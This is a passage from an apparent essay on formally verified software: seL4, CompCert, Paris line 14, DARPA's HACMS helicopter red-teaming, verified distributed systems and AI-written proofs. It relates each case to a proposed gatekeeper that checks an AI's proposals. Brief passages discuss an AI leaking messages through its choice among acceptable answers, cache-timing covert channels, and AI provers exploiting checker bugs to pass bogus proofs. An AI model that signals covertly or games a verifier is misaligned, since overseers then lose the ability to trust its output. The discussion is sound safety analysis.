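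Programmers had been building L4-family microkernels since the 1990s, so the group had a fairly clear idea of what such a kernel should do and how fast it should be. The design also drew on EROS, an earlier system that used capabilities, the same kind of access token as in PSOS. Earlier attempts at proof had shown what would be hard. In the 1970s a team at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. Most of the proof effort went into invariants, which are facts about a system's data that every operation must keep true.

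Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that kernel programmers normally start from the hardware, because speed depends on low-level details, while proof specialists start from an abstract model, because complexity makes proofs laborious. As a compromise, the group wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics for a tool to translate the prototype into definitions for the Isabelle proof assistant.

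The programmers connected the prototype to a simulated processor and ran real programs on it to try out the design before writing the final code. Meanwhile, the proof team wrote the abstract specification by hand and began proving that the design satisfied it. When a proof failed, the two teams could change the design, the specification or both. The first version had no interrupts and only one address space, and the programmers added the missing features in later rounds. They then rewrote the prototype in C by hand, because the software that runs Haskell programs is much bigger than the kernel.

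The first stage of proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one. About half fixed design mistakes, such as missing checks on what a program passes to the kernel, and the rest made the proof easier. So seL4 had a specification before it had C code, but nobody froze it before design began. The process was closer to the prototyping that the National Research Council recommended to the FBI than to the FAA's four-year design competition. The builders wrote the abstract specification themselves, in about four person-months, and could change it without renegotiating a contract.

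The prototype also seems to have saved effort. Writing it and the C code took 2.2 person-years, whereas a standard cost model predicts about 4 for a program of this length, and an earlier L4 kernel took about 6.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The original proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The scheduler, which chooses the thread of a program to run next, shows how they differ. The abstract specification lets the kernel pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. The executable specification, which comes from the Haskell prototype, has the kernel search the queues from the highest priority down and let threads of equal priority take turns. The C code implements the same search with pointers and packed bits.

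A refinement proof has to show that the abstract specification allows everything the C code does. The team defined a relation between the states of a detailed description and the states of a more abstract one. They proved that whenever the two are in related states and the detailed one takes a step, the abstract one has a permitted step after which their states are still related. By induction, every run of the detailed description matches a permitted run of the abstract one. The team proved this for the C code against the executable specification, and for the executable specification against the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

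The seL4 team proved over 150 invariants, which are facts that no kernel operation ever breaks. This took about 80% of the effort in the first stage of proof, and invariants had taken most of the work at UCLA too. For example, seL4 must never reuse a piece of memory while something still refers to it, and it decides whether reuse is safe with one quick comparison of pointers. To prove that this comparison is enough, the team needed a chain of invariants about every object in the kernel.

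The model of user programs, by contrast, is very simple. A program may make any change to memory it has access to and may call the kernel with any arguments. The proof therefore covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones, and nobody has to predict what a program will do. This is a sound over-approximation, like the range for the tank's outflow. A gatekeeper's designers can treat the AI in the same way, but they can't treat its surroundings so simply if the specification is about harm to people.

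Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *seL4* that their proof implies the kernel never crashes, never overruns a buffer and always returns from a call, provided the proof's assumptions hold. They add that this doesn't make seL4 secure for every purpose. Security needs its own definition, which depends on what people use the kernel for.

The group later supplied such definitions. Integrity means that a program can't change anything unless the system's access policy allows it. The group proved integrity only for the abstract specification, which took 7.4 person-months, and the refinement proof extended the result to the code. They estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

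Confidentiality means that a program can't obtain information it has no right to read. It was harder to prove because refinement doesn't automatically preserve secrecy. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to set a public variable to either 0 or 1. A kernel that copies a secret bit into that variable satisfies the specification but leaks the secret. The team had to remove every such choice that a program could observe. They also changed the scheduler so that it switches between separated groups of programs on a fixed rota. This took 40.7 person-months, more than five times as much work as integrity. Ammann raises the same problem with AI, which could send messages through its choice among acceptable answers. Her strictest solution, to allow only one answer, is much like the seL4 team's.

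A further proof connects the C code to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. An automatic tool compares the two versions function by function. By 2014 it worked for nearly the whole kernel at a modest level of compiler optimisation. At the higher level that the team normally used, it worked for only 214 of 266 functions. Compiling at the lower level, which allowed the fuller proof, typically made the kernel 15% to 25% slower.

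### How the design made proof possible

The group made seL4 easier to verify by keeping difficult parts out of the kernel. Device drivers run as ordinary programs. The kernel has a mechanism for handing out memory, but other programs decide who gets how much, so the group had to prove only that the mechanism works. The specification didn't have to include an allocation policy, on which users might disagree.

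Other choices simplified the proof of what remained. Each kernel call first checks its arguments without changing anything, and then carries out an operation that cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo half-finished work. The verified version runs on a single processor and checks for interrupts only at a few chosen points. The programmers also avoided some features of C, including "goto" statements and calls through function pointers.

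These restrictions lengthened the worst-case time seL4 took to respond to an interrupt. The guaranteed limit was 481 microseconds, about ten times what the team thought possible without the requirement for proof. But seL4 passed messages between programs, which matters most to a microkernel's speed, almost as fast as the best unverified L4 kernels. The UCLA team's simplifications had made their kernel about ten times slower, so seL4's message speed was an advance.

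The proofs still assume that the hardware works, that the assembly code is correct and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. They also leave out about 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 project's current list of assumptions, still includes this start-up code. The confidentiality proof has further conditions, for example that devices cannot write directly to memory. It doesn't cover timing, so a program might still work out a secret from how long an operation takes.

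The team found one gap in the formal model on their own hardware. A development board often produced interrupts that the model treats as impossible. According to the model, the code that handled them could never run and so could be deleted. Klein and colleagues point out that the model could easily include the fault, but someone first had to notice it on the real board.

### What seL4 cost

Published figures for the effort behind seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years, because they count different things:

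| What the figure covers | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 |
| Reusable tools, libraries and methods | 9 |
| Correctness proof including those tools | about 20 |
| Whole project up to 2009 | 25 |
| Later proofs of integrity and confidentiality | about 4 |
| Later proof about the machine code | 2 |

*Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, gives 25 person-years as the total for design, documentation, programming and verification. Klein adds in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that this total includes exploratory work and models that the team never used in the final proof. He counts about 12 person-years for verifying the kernel itself, close to the 11 in the table.

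Heiser complains on his blog, microkerneldude, that other researchers keep saying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. He says the right figures are 11 person-years and 165,000 lines, because the larger ones include reusable libraries and proofs that a program generated. His figures are the right ones for predicting the effort of verifying a second kernel. But a project in a field without such tools would have to build them first, so 20 person-years is a better guide to the effort it would need.

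In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimate that seL4 took about five times as much effort as good ordinary engineering. Their baseline is the cost model's prediction of 4 person-years for an unverified kernel. The kernel and its correctness proof took 22.7 person-years, or 5.7 times that. The ratio would be about ten if the baseline were the 2.2 person-years the team actually spent writing the kernel. The team also expected a second kernel and its proof to take only 8 person-years, twice the model's prediction for an unverified one. A factor of five is therefore a fair summary of the first attempt, but planners can't assume it applies to other software.

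A fairer comparison may be with other software certified to a high standard. Manufacturers estimate that certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, costs about $1,000 a line. seL4 cost about $362 a line, and its proof covered the code itself, which even the highest level doesn't require. Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since certification involves more than verification.

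Changing the kernel after the proof could take a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions about capabilities throughout the kernel. The basic job of an L4 kernel was already settled, which helped.

### CompCert's theorem

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. If the compiler makes a mistake, a proof about the original program may not apply to the version that runs. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it doesn't make such mistakes. Xavier Leroy led the project at the French research institute INRIA from the mid-2000s.

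Let S be a source program and T the machine code that CompCert produces from it. In the wording of CompCert's *Context and motivations*, if the compiler produces T without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of T is one of the possible observable behaviours of S. Observable behaviour means whether the program finishes and what it exchanges with the outside world. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states the condition more exactly:

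if S is safe, then every behaviour of T is also a behaviour of S

S is safe if it can never perform an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem includes the words "one of" because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression.

The theorem doesn't depend on what S is for. If S is a badly designed program for controlling a reactor, CompCert will translate the bad design accurately. CompCert's specification is far easier to write than one for the reactor, because it requires only "the same behaviour as before" and doesn't have to define good behaviour. The AI that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for translating C into Rust would have the same kind of specification.

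Like the tank's requirement, the theorem allows a useless result: as Leroy points out, a compiler that reported an error for every program would satisfy it. He leaves it to testing to show whether CompCert accepts the programs people need.

### One pass at a time

The version of CompCert that Leroy describes translates C in 14 passes, through 8 intermediate languages. If no pass introduces new behaviour, neither does the whole sequence, so the team could prove the passes separately. Each pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines of specification and proof. Heiser doubts that anyone could divide seL4 in this way, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else.

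The proof for a pass uses the same step-by-step matching as the seL4 proof. Consider the pass that assigns variables to registers, the few very fast storage places inside a processor. Take this program:

1. x = 3
2. y = x + 1
3. z = y × 2
4. return z

The compiler can put all three variables in one register, r:

1. r = 3
2. r = r + 1
3. r = r × 2
4. return r

To prove the translation correct, we need a relation between the two programs that holds after every step. The relation is that each variable equals its register if the program will read that variable again before changing it. We can't require this of every variable, because after step 2, x is 3 and y is 4, and r can't be both. After step 1, the program will read x again, and both x and r are 3. After step 2 it will read y, and both y and r are 4. After step 3 it will read z, and both z and r are 8. Both programs return 8.

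If step 3 were z = x + y, the program would still need x after step 2. Putting x and y in the same register would then give 4 + 4 = 8 instead of the correct 3 + 4 = 7. In general, two variables with different values may not share a register while the program still needs both. Leroy's team proved that if a register assignment obeys rules of this kind, each step of any program preserves the relation.

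### An unverified step with a verified check

Assigning registers well is hard. The problem can be treated as colouring a graph, in which each variable is a point and a line joins any two variables that cannot share a register. Each colour stands for a register, and the compiler must give joined points different colours. The best fast methods are complicated, and proving them correct would have taken a lot of work.

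CompCert's developers wrote the colouring program as ordinary, unverified code and instead proved the correctness of a small checker for its results. The checker confirms that the two ends of every line have different colours. It also checks that no variable has a forbidden register or one of the wrong type, such as a register for whole numbers when the variable holds a fraction. If a check fails, the compiler stops with an error. A mistake in the colouring program can therefore prevent a program from compiling, but it can't make the compiler produce wrong code.

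This is a small example of a gatekeeper. The theorem would still hold if the colouring program were a neural network or a hostile AI. The method works because a program can quickly check the few precise conditions that correctness requires, and because stopping does no harm. Leroy notes that a checker for whole translations must sometimes reject correct ones. This is the loss of completeness that the undecidability results predict, and compiler users can tolerate it.

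### CompCert's size, cost and use

At the time of Leroy's paper, CompCert had taken about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. About 14% of the lines were the compiler itself, 10% defined the meaning of the languages and 76% were proof. By Leroy's 2011 talk *Verifying a compiler*, it had grown to 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. On a small set of test programs, CompCert's code ran 12% slower than code from the widely used compiler GCC at its second optimisation level, and more than twice as fast as GCC's code without optimisation.

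Much of what CompCert needed existed before the project began. Two researchers published the first proof of a compiler, for simple arithmetic, in 1967, and others checked it by machine in 1972. Leroy calls CompCert's compilation methods textbook technology from the early 1990s. The C standard and the PowerPC processor, for which the first version produced code, had both been in use for years. His team had to describe C and the PowerPC mathematically, then prove that a conventional compiler respected those descriptions.

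Even so, the description was hard to write. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a group of software conferences, that an early challenge was to define a realistic meaning for C. The C standard is written in prose and leaves many cases undefined. The formal definition of CompCert's version of C took 1,100 lines, short enough for experts to review and test. Leroy considers the match between this definition and real C perhaps the most delicate thing users must trust, because no proof can establish it.

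Users of that version also had to trust the parser, which reads the source text, and the assembler and linker, which turn CompCert's output into an executable file. They had to trust Coq too, and the tools that turned the Coq definitions into a working compiler. Leroy worries least about Coq, since a small program checks every proof.

Engineers now use CompCert for safety-critical work. MTU adopted it to compile the software that controls diesel engines for emergency power in nuclear plants. The industry paper *CompCert* describes how the compiler contributed to certification under the nuclear standard IEC 60880. Framatome also switched to CompCert for part of the toolchain behind its reactor safety systems. According to CompCert's project site, the compiler now accepts almost all of the 2011 C standard and produces code for four families of processors. Its users are mostly in fields where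 regulators already demand expensive evidence, so its success doesn't show that ordinary software companies would pay for it.

### Paris Métro line 14

seL4 and CompCert have specifications about computers alone. Line 14's software has to stop trains from colliding. The line opened in October 1998 as the first driverless metro in Paris. RATP, the city's public transport operator, ordered the control system from Matra Transport International, now part of Siemens.

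RATP had been using a computer system called SACEM to protect trains on line A of the RER, the regional railway, since 1989. SACEM allowed trains to run every two minutes instead of every two and a half. Its developers wrote the code and then proved that it met certain conditions. The certification authorities asked for evidence that these were the right conditions, so engineers used the B method, devised by Jean-Raymond Abrial, to write a formal specification for the existing code.

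For line 14, Matra's engineers started with the B specification and derived the code from it. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that RATP and its partners had also helped turn the B tools into an industrial product. The line therefore began with a tested method and an operator that knew what had gone wrong the first time.

In B, engineers first describe an abstract machine, which has variables, an invariant and a set of operations. They then replace it with more detailed versions, one step at a time. At each step, a tool lists the proof obligations, which are the statements that must be true for the step to be correct. The tool proves most of them automatically, and engineers prove the rest. The last version uses a restricted programming language, simple enough for the tool to translate into Ada, a language common in safety-critical systems.

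In a much simplified example, a track consists of numbered blocks, with one train in block 4 and another in block 9. The software must tell the train in block 4 how far it may go. Under the abstract specification, the limit can be block 4 or any later block, as long as every block after 4 up to and including the limit is free. The permitted answers are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

A detailed version sets m = 4 and adds 1 to m while the next block exists and is free. The main proof obligation is to show that the blocks after 4 up to m are always free. This is true at the start, when there are no such blocks, and it stays true because the program adds a block only after finding it free. When the program stops, at m = 8, its answer is therefore one the specification allows.

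The real software was much larger. The B model ran to about 110,000 lines. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, reports 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations. The tool proved all but 8.1% of these automatically. People proved the remaining 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months, or about 16 proofs per person per working day. Bonvoisin gives a higher figure of 150,000 lines of Ada, which may reflect a different way of counting or include later additions.

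The seven person-months for line 14 aren't comparable with seL4's 11 person-years, because they leave out the time engineers spent writing the model and arranging it so that the tool could prove so much. B's restricted language also has no pointers, whereas many of seL4's hardest invariants concern references from one object to another. Line 14 still shows that people can prove a program ten times as long as seL4 if they structure it to suit the tool.

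### What protects the trains besides the proof

Only the safety-critical part of line 14's software has a proof. Bonvoisin's diagrams show the functions that drive a train separately from those that protect it. The driving software chooses the speed and stopping point, but it has to stay within the safe limits on distance and speed that the protection software calculates. This arrangement is a gatekeeper for a physical system and has been in public service since 1998. Unproved code can make up a large share of such systems. In one later B project, engineers wrote about 110,000 lines by hand for functions that didn't affect safety, slightly more than in the whole B model.

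The proof also doesn't cover the translation of the operator's requirements into B, or the physical facts the software relies on. If the protection software has wrong data about where the train is, how well its brakes work or how the track is laid out, the proved program will calculate a wrong limit. Matra guarded against processor faults with the Vital Coded Processor, a technique that stores check codes with the data so that an error in the calculation is very likely to be detected. RATP also ran its own tests.

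Matra had advantages that the FAA's contractors lacked. Railway engineers had agreed for over a century on the central requirement, that two trains must not occupy the same stretch of track. The line's own tunnels and platform doors keep other traffic and most people out of the trains' way. If anything looks wrong, a train can brake, and a stationary train is usually safe. A self-driving car has none of these advantages to the same extent, even though its rules for following another vehicle resemble the limit on a train's movement.

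More than ten years after line 14 opened, its safety software was still at version 1.0, and nobody had found a bug in it. The line has now run for over 25 years, and CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* credits the B method for its reliability, though CLEARSY has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the main tool for B. The long service record is good evidence that the whole system works. But there is no comparison line with the same processors, tests and platform doors but conventionally written software, so we can't tell how much of the safety came from the proof.

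## Observation and attack: how verified systems fared in use

Compilers are easier to compare than metro lines because many do the same job and researchers can give them all the same program to translate.

### Random programs against CompCert

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of testing 11 compilers, including CompCert, with randomly generated C programs. The team's tool, Csmith, generates programs that each end by printing a checksum of their variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the others, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. The method needs programs with only one correct result, so the team designed Csmith to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour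 in the C standard.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The testing found more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

CompCert had six wrong-code bugs in its front end, the part that first processes the source program, which had no proof at the time. One of them affected the expression

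−1 <= (1 && x)

In C, the part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1, but CompCert's code returned 0. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover C's automatic conversions between number types.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field for that number can't hold anything below −32,768. The model left out this limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler to catch numbers that didn't fit. It did, so no faulty program resulted, but the proof had accepted an instruction that doesn't exist on a real PowerPC.

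The team found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's proved passes after the equivalent of about six years of testing on one processor. Every other compiler tested had errors in its "middle end", the stage that improves the code. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors at all.

Csmith's programs had no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the tests covered only part of C. Ordinary bug fixing can also make a compiler much more reliable. LLVM 2.8 mistranslated only about two of a million random programs. But that was partly because its developers had fixed bugs that Csmith found, so a different kind of test might expose many more. CompCert's proof covers even programs unlike any that a test generator produces, as long as its definitions of C and the processor are right. John Regehr, one of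 Csmith's creators, later wrote that people who want confidence in CompCert must either examine those definitions or compare its output with other compilers' output.

### An attack on a helicopter

Csmith's tests were random, whereas an attacker looks for weak points. DARPA, the US military's research agency, arranged a more hostile test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. A red team of professional hackers attacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, before and after engineers rebuilt its software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues write in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into the original version within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the hackers could then have crashed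 the helicopter or diverted it anywhere.

The helicopter has a flight computer, which moves the controls, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs equipment such as a camera. Most of the work went into the mission computer, because an outside attacker can reach the flight computer only through it. Its original software was a single Linux application with 87,000 lines of C++.

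Researchers first tried out their methods on a small quadcopter, as Fisher explains in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. They rebuilt the mission computer's software in stages:

1. They ran the old software, Linux included, in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split it into several virtual machines and allowed only narrow channels between them, which seL4 enforces.
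3. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management functions as small components that run without Linux. For these they used Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors.

The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine. The engineers assumed that an attacker would get control of it, so the mission manager checks whatever data it sends.

The red team had the design documents and the source code. DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, says the hackers had six weeks and failed to get in. DARPA then gave them full control of the camera's partition, but they could neither break out of it nor disrupt anything else. In February 2017 the engineers repeated the test in flight with a safety pilot on board. One attack introduced a virus through a USB device, and another tried to change the route through the camera software. Neither affected the helicopter's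 safe operation. In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot Heiser (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that they had failed too.

According to DARPA's case study, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods". Much of that code was in Ivory, a language that prevents crashes and memory errors but doesn't ensure that a program does the right thing. The main part with a full proof of correctness was seL4, at about 10,000 lines of C. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Informal arguments linked the separate proofs, and no theorem covered either vehicle as a whole.

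It isn't possible to say how much of the improvement came from proof, because the rebuilt helicopter added partitions, a safer language and a verified kernel. No published account describes an attack on the same partitions with an unverified kernel. The red team was also more cautious than DARPA, which says on its website that the system has never been hacked. In its final report, the team found the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack".

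The engineers had kept the specification manageable by setting aside radio jamming and treating any command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft. So the specification covered who could give orders, without having to define a harmful flight. A gatekeeper can use the same architecture to confine an AI system, and seL4 can ensure that the AI's proposals reach only the gatekeeper. But the gatekeeper still has to identify harmful proposals, which HACMS did not test.

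### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and ran it with a tool that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and simulated operating-system errors. They found 16 bugs:

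| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

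None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on their data, although the team spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs. The team also reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

Most of the bugs came from assumptions about other software. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its developers used UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. One of Verdi's crashes occurred in code that a tool generated from a proved function. The function called itself once for each log entry that another machine had missed, and it ran out of memory when that machine was more than 500,000 requests behind. Its answer would have been correct, but the proof didn't cover memory use.

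IronFleet's code did ignore duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. A bank using the altered version could make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission in the specification and didn't consider it a bug, and they added a comment to the code to make it clear. Even experts reading the same specification could disagree about whether it had a gap.

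The build-tool bug was more alarming, because it could make any program appear verified, including one that asserted a falsehood. The tool stopped reading the prover's output after the first message and missed a second one reporting that the prover had crashed. This could easily have happened, since IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. The bug was not in the part of the software that reasons about proofs.

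### Leaks through timing

seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out timing, which a program can use to pass on secrets. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories that programs share. Suppose a Trojan program wants to send one secret bit to a spy program, and the access policy forbids all communication between them. The spy fills the cache with its own data and waits. To send a 1, the Trojan reads a lot of its own memory, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing. When the spy runs again, it times how long its data takes to read. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0.

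Neither program has touched the other's memory, so seL4's theorems are still true. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes the work on closing this model gap, which was still going on in 2026. The kernel has to either divide each piece of hidden processor state between the programs or clear it when switching from one to the other. It can divide the large caches by giving each program memory that uses a different part of the cache. The caches inside each processor core are too small to divide this way, so the kernel has to clear them. How long this takes may depend on what the Trojan did, so the kernel waits until a fixed moment, late enough for the slowest case, before it starts the spy.

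Software can't do this alone. An earlier study by the same group found that the x86 and Arm processors it examined had no instruction to clear some of the hidden state, so no kernel could close every leak on them. A kernel could instead overwrite a cache with harmless data, but proving that this works would require an accurate model of how each cache chooses what to discard, and manufacturers are unlikely to publish that information. The group has therefore proposed a new contract between hardware and software, and with colleagues in Zurich it has an experimental RISC-V processor that provides the missing functions. When the proof is finished, it will apply only to processors that meet this contract.

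Sison also describes a gap between seL4's abstract specification and its reference manual, which people rely on when they write programs for the kernel. Nobody had proved that the specification behaves as the manual describes, so a project to verify software on top of seL4 had to assume it. The hardest cases are calls in which one program waits for another, because many unrelated events can happen in the kernel before the call returns. Proofs for a few such calls were almost complete in 2026, some 17 years after the original proof.

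### Code that a specification ignores

Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a program and checks whether it still passes verification. On one IronFleet function, the tool needed about 8,000 attempts on average to find the missing rule about duplicates. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) describe a faster method they developed at Amazon for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They call a statement "covered" if some change to it could make verification fail. Instead of trying changes one by one, they label each statement and have the prover report which labels it used in the proof.

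One example is binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Dafny automatically requires a proof that the program never reads beyond the ends of the list. Without another requirement, the lines that return the answer could return anything and the program would still pass. The new method marks those lines as uncovered.

The method can also reveal a proof that succeeds only because its assumptions contradict each other. In another example, a search function is specified to return a position strictly between two others. If those two are adjacent, no such position exists, and a verifier that assumes the specification holds can prove anything. In this case, it proves that an entry in the list [42, 43] equals 45.

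Tomb and Joshi tried the method on four collections of Dafny code with about 22,800 proof goals, and it produced 707 warnings. About three-quarters concerned assumptions or intermediate steps that the proofs didn't need. But 69 came from a contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms, which its developers have since fixed. The method increased total verification time by 20% to 73%.

The method can still miss some gaps, because the prover may list a statement that it didn't need. A more basic limitation is that the method starts from existing code. It can reveal a line of a program that the specification doesn't cover, but not a requirement that nobody thought of or wrote code for. A world model that leaves out a way of causing harm would have the same problem.

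*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that build verified software, includes a check for wrong specifications. AI agents tried to prove that a specification was false for the reference program, impossible for any program to satisfy, or in conflict with another specification. They found 38 defects in 9 of the benchmark's 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 and Codex found 30, including 25 that both found. If the two had searched independently, that overlap would suggest a total of about 40, leaving about two undiscovered. But two AI models may well overlook the same defects. The check also misses specifications that are too weak, because they are true and contradict nothing.

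The company Cryspen advertises its cryptographic library libcrux as formally verified. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) lists several defects in Cryspen's code and describes a bug from late 2025 that silently gave wrong results on some platforms. In a later post, Symbolic Software (2026) reported that since August 2024 the library's formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard, had described a different function from the one in the published standard. If so, even a complete proof would have checked the code against the wrong definition. Symbolic Software is an open critic of Cryspen, so its wider judgement of the company calls for some caution, but its claim about the specification is easy to check against the published standard.

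### Bugs under the proof and in the checker

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. A program that never compressed anything would also satisfy this theorem alone. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code had proofs, and had the agent attack the code over a weekend.

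After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the proved code, but it had found a crash in the unproved code that reads archive files. This code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory.

The agent also found a fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes and could then copy far more data into them. The fault was in every version of Lean up to that time, and no proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because they all assumed that the runtime worked.

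Bugs in proof tools can also make false proofs appear valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its usual check marks beside a short, bogus proof. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that random tests have exposed many faults in other tools, including fifty in Frama-C, which analyses C programs, and others in commercial tools that chip designers rely on to approve hardware.

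A small verified checker, like the one for CompCert's register assignments, avoids most of these problems. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build such checkers for the results of larger tools. Reviewers still found a false proof that had got through at the point where unverified code relays the checker's verdict.

An engineer is unlikely to come across a bug like the one in Lean by accident. An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept is much more likely to find it, and may not distinguish a proof that exploits the bug from a real one. Developers of a gatekeeper should therefore run each proof through several independent checkers, which takes little work compared with finding the proof.

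### Faults at the edge

Nearly all the faults in these systems lay outside the proved code, in the specification, the model, the tools or the adjacent unproved code. This is partly true by definition, because a valid proof rules out the errors it covers. But the tests also show that proof removed errors that were common in similar unproved software. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a fault can survive in proved code only if a mistake in the specification or the tools happens to hide it.

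The faulty interface code in the three distributed systems was also small, typically a few hundred lines, and a test kit that Fonseca and colleagues built for it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Engineers can also extend proofs to cover more of what surrounds a program. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that include formal models of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux runs a program. The proofs show that the program ends normally on every input below 64 megabytes, whatever the modelled operating system does. People still have to trust the two models and the statement of the theorem.

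Extending a proof about a compiler or a kernel to cover more of the system eventually leads to the processor, which has a manual and a manufacturer who can add an instruction if the proof needs one. Extending a proof about a gatekeeper for general AI leads to people, economies and ecosystems, which have no manual and which nobody can redesign to make a proof easier. If the pattern holds, such a gatekeeper would approve a harmful action because its model left out the way the harm came about, as seL4's model left out the cache, or because its specification allowed the action, and rarely because of a wrong step in a proof.

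Testing would be harder too. Researchers found the faults in CompCert and lean-zip by running millions of trials that took little effort and hurt nobody, and Yang and colleagues had ten other compilers for comparison. The builders of a power-grid gatekeeper could come fairly close to this by listing the sensors, switches and data formats at its boundary and testing each against recorded or simulated faults. The builders of an open-world gatekeeper could not complete such a list, and they would learn of some missing items only through accidents.

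## Trials of proof at scale: human cost and AI provers

The verified programs that did best under testing and attack were small. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and a gatekeeper for a power grid would probably need a much longer specification than seL4's. Whether anyone could verify it depends on how quickly the effort of proof grows with size. When people wrote the proofs by hand, the effort appeared to grow fast enough to rule out very large systems. In 2026, AI agents wrote the proofs for a whole kernel in about three months, and the hardest part left for people was deciding what to prove.

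### How cost grows when people write the proofs

Engineers build a large proof from lemmas, smaller theorems that later steps rely on. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) measured 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and from the two largest software proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of work in Isabelle. The length of a proof grew with the square of the size of its statement, so a statement twice as large typically needed a proof four times as long. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, researchers had already found in nine projects related to seL4 that effort rises in proportion to the length of the proof, so doubling the size of a statement should quadruple the effort too.

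Heiser writes on microkerneldude that he finds this intuitive, because to prove an invariant, engineers have to consider all the data that can affect it and all the code that can change that data. Ten operations on ten data structures give 100 combinations to check, and twenty operations on twenty structures give 400.

He then works out what engineers could save by dividing a system into modules. Suppose the cost of verifying a specification of size S is

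V = cS²

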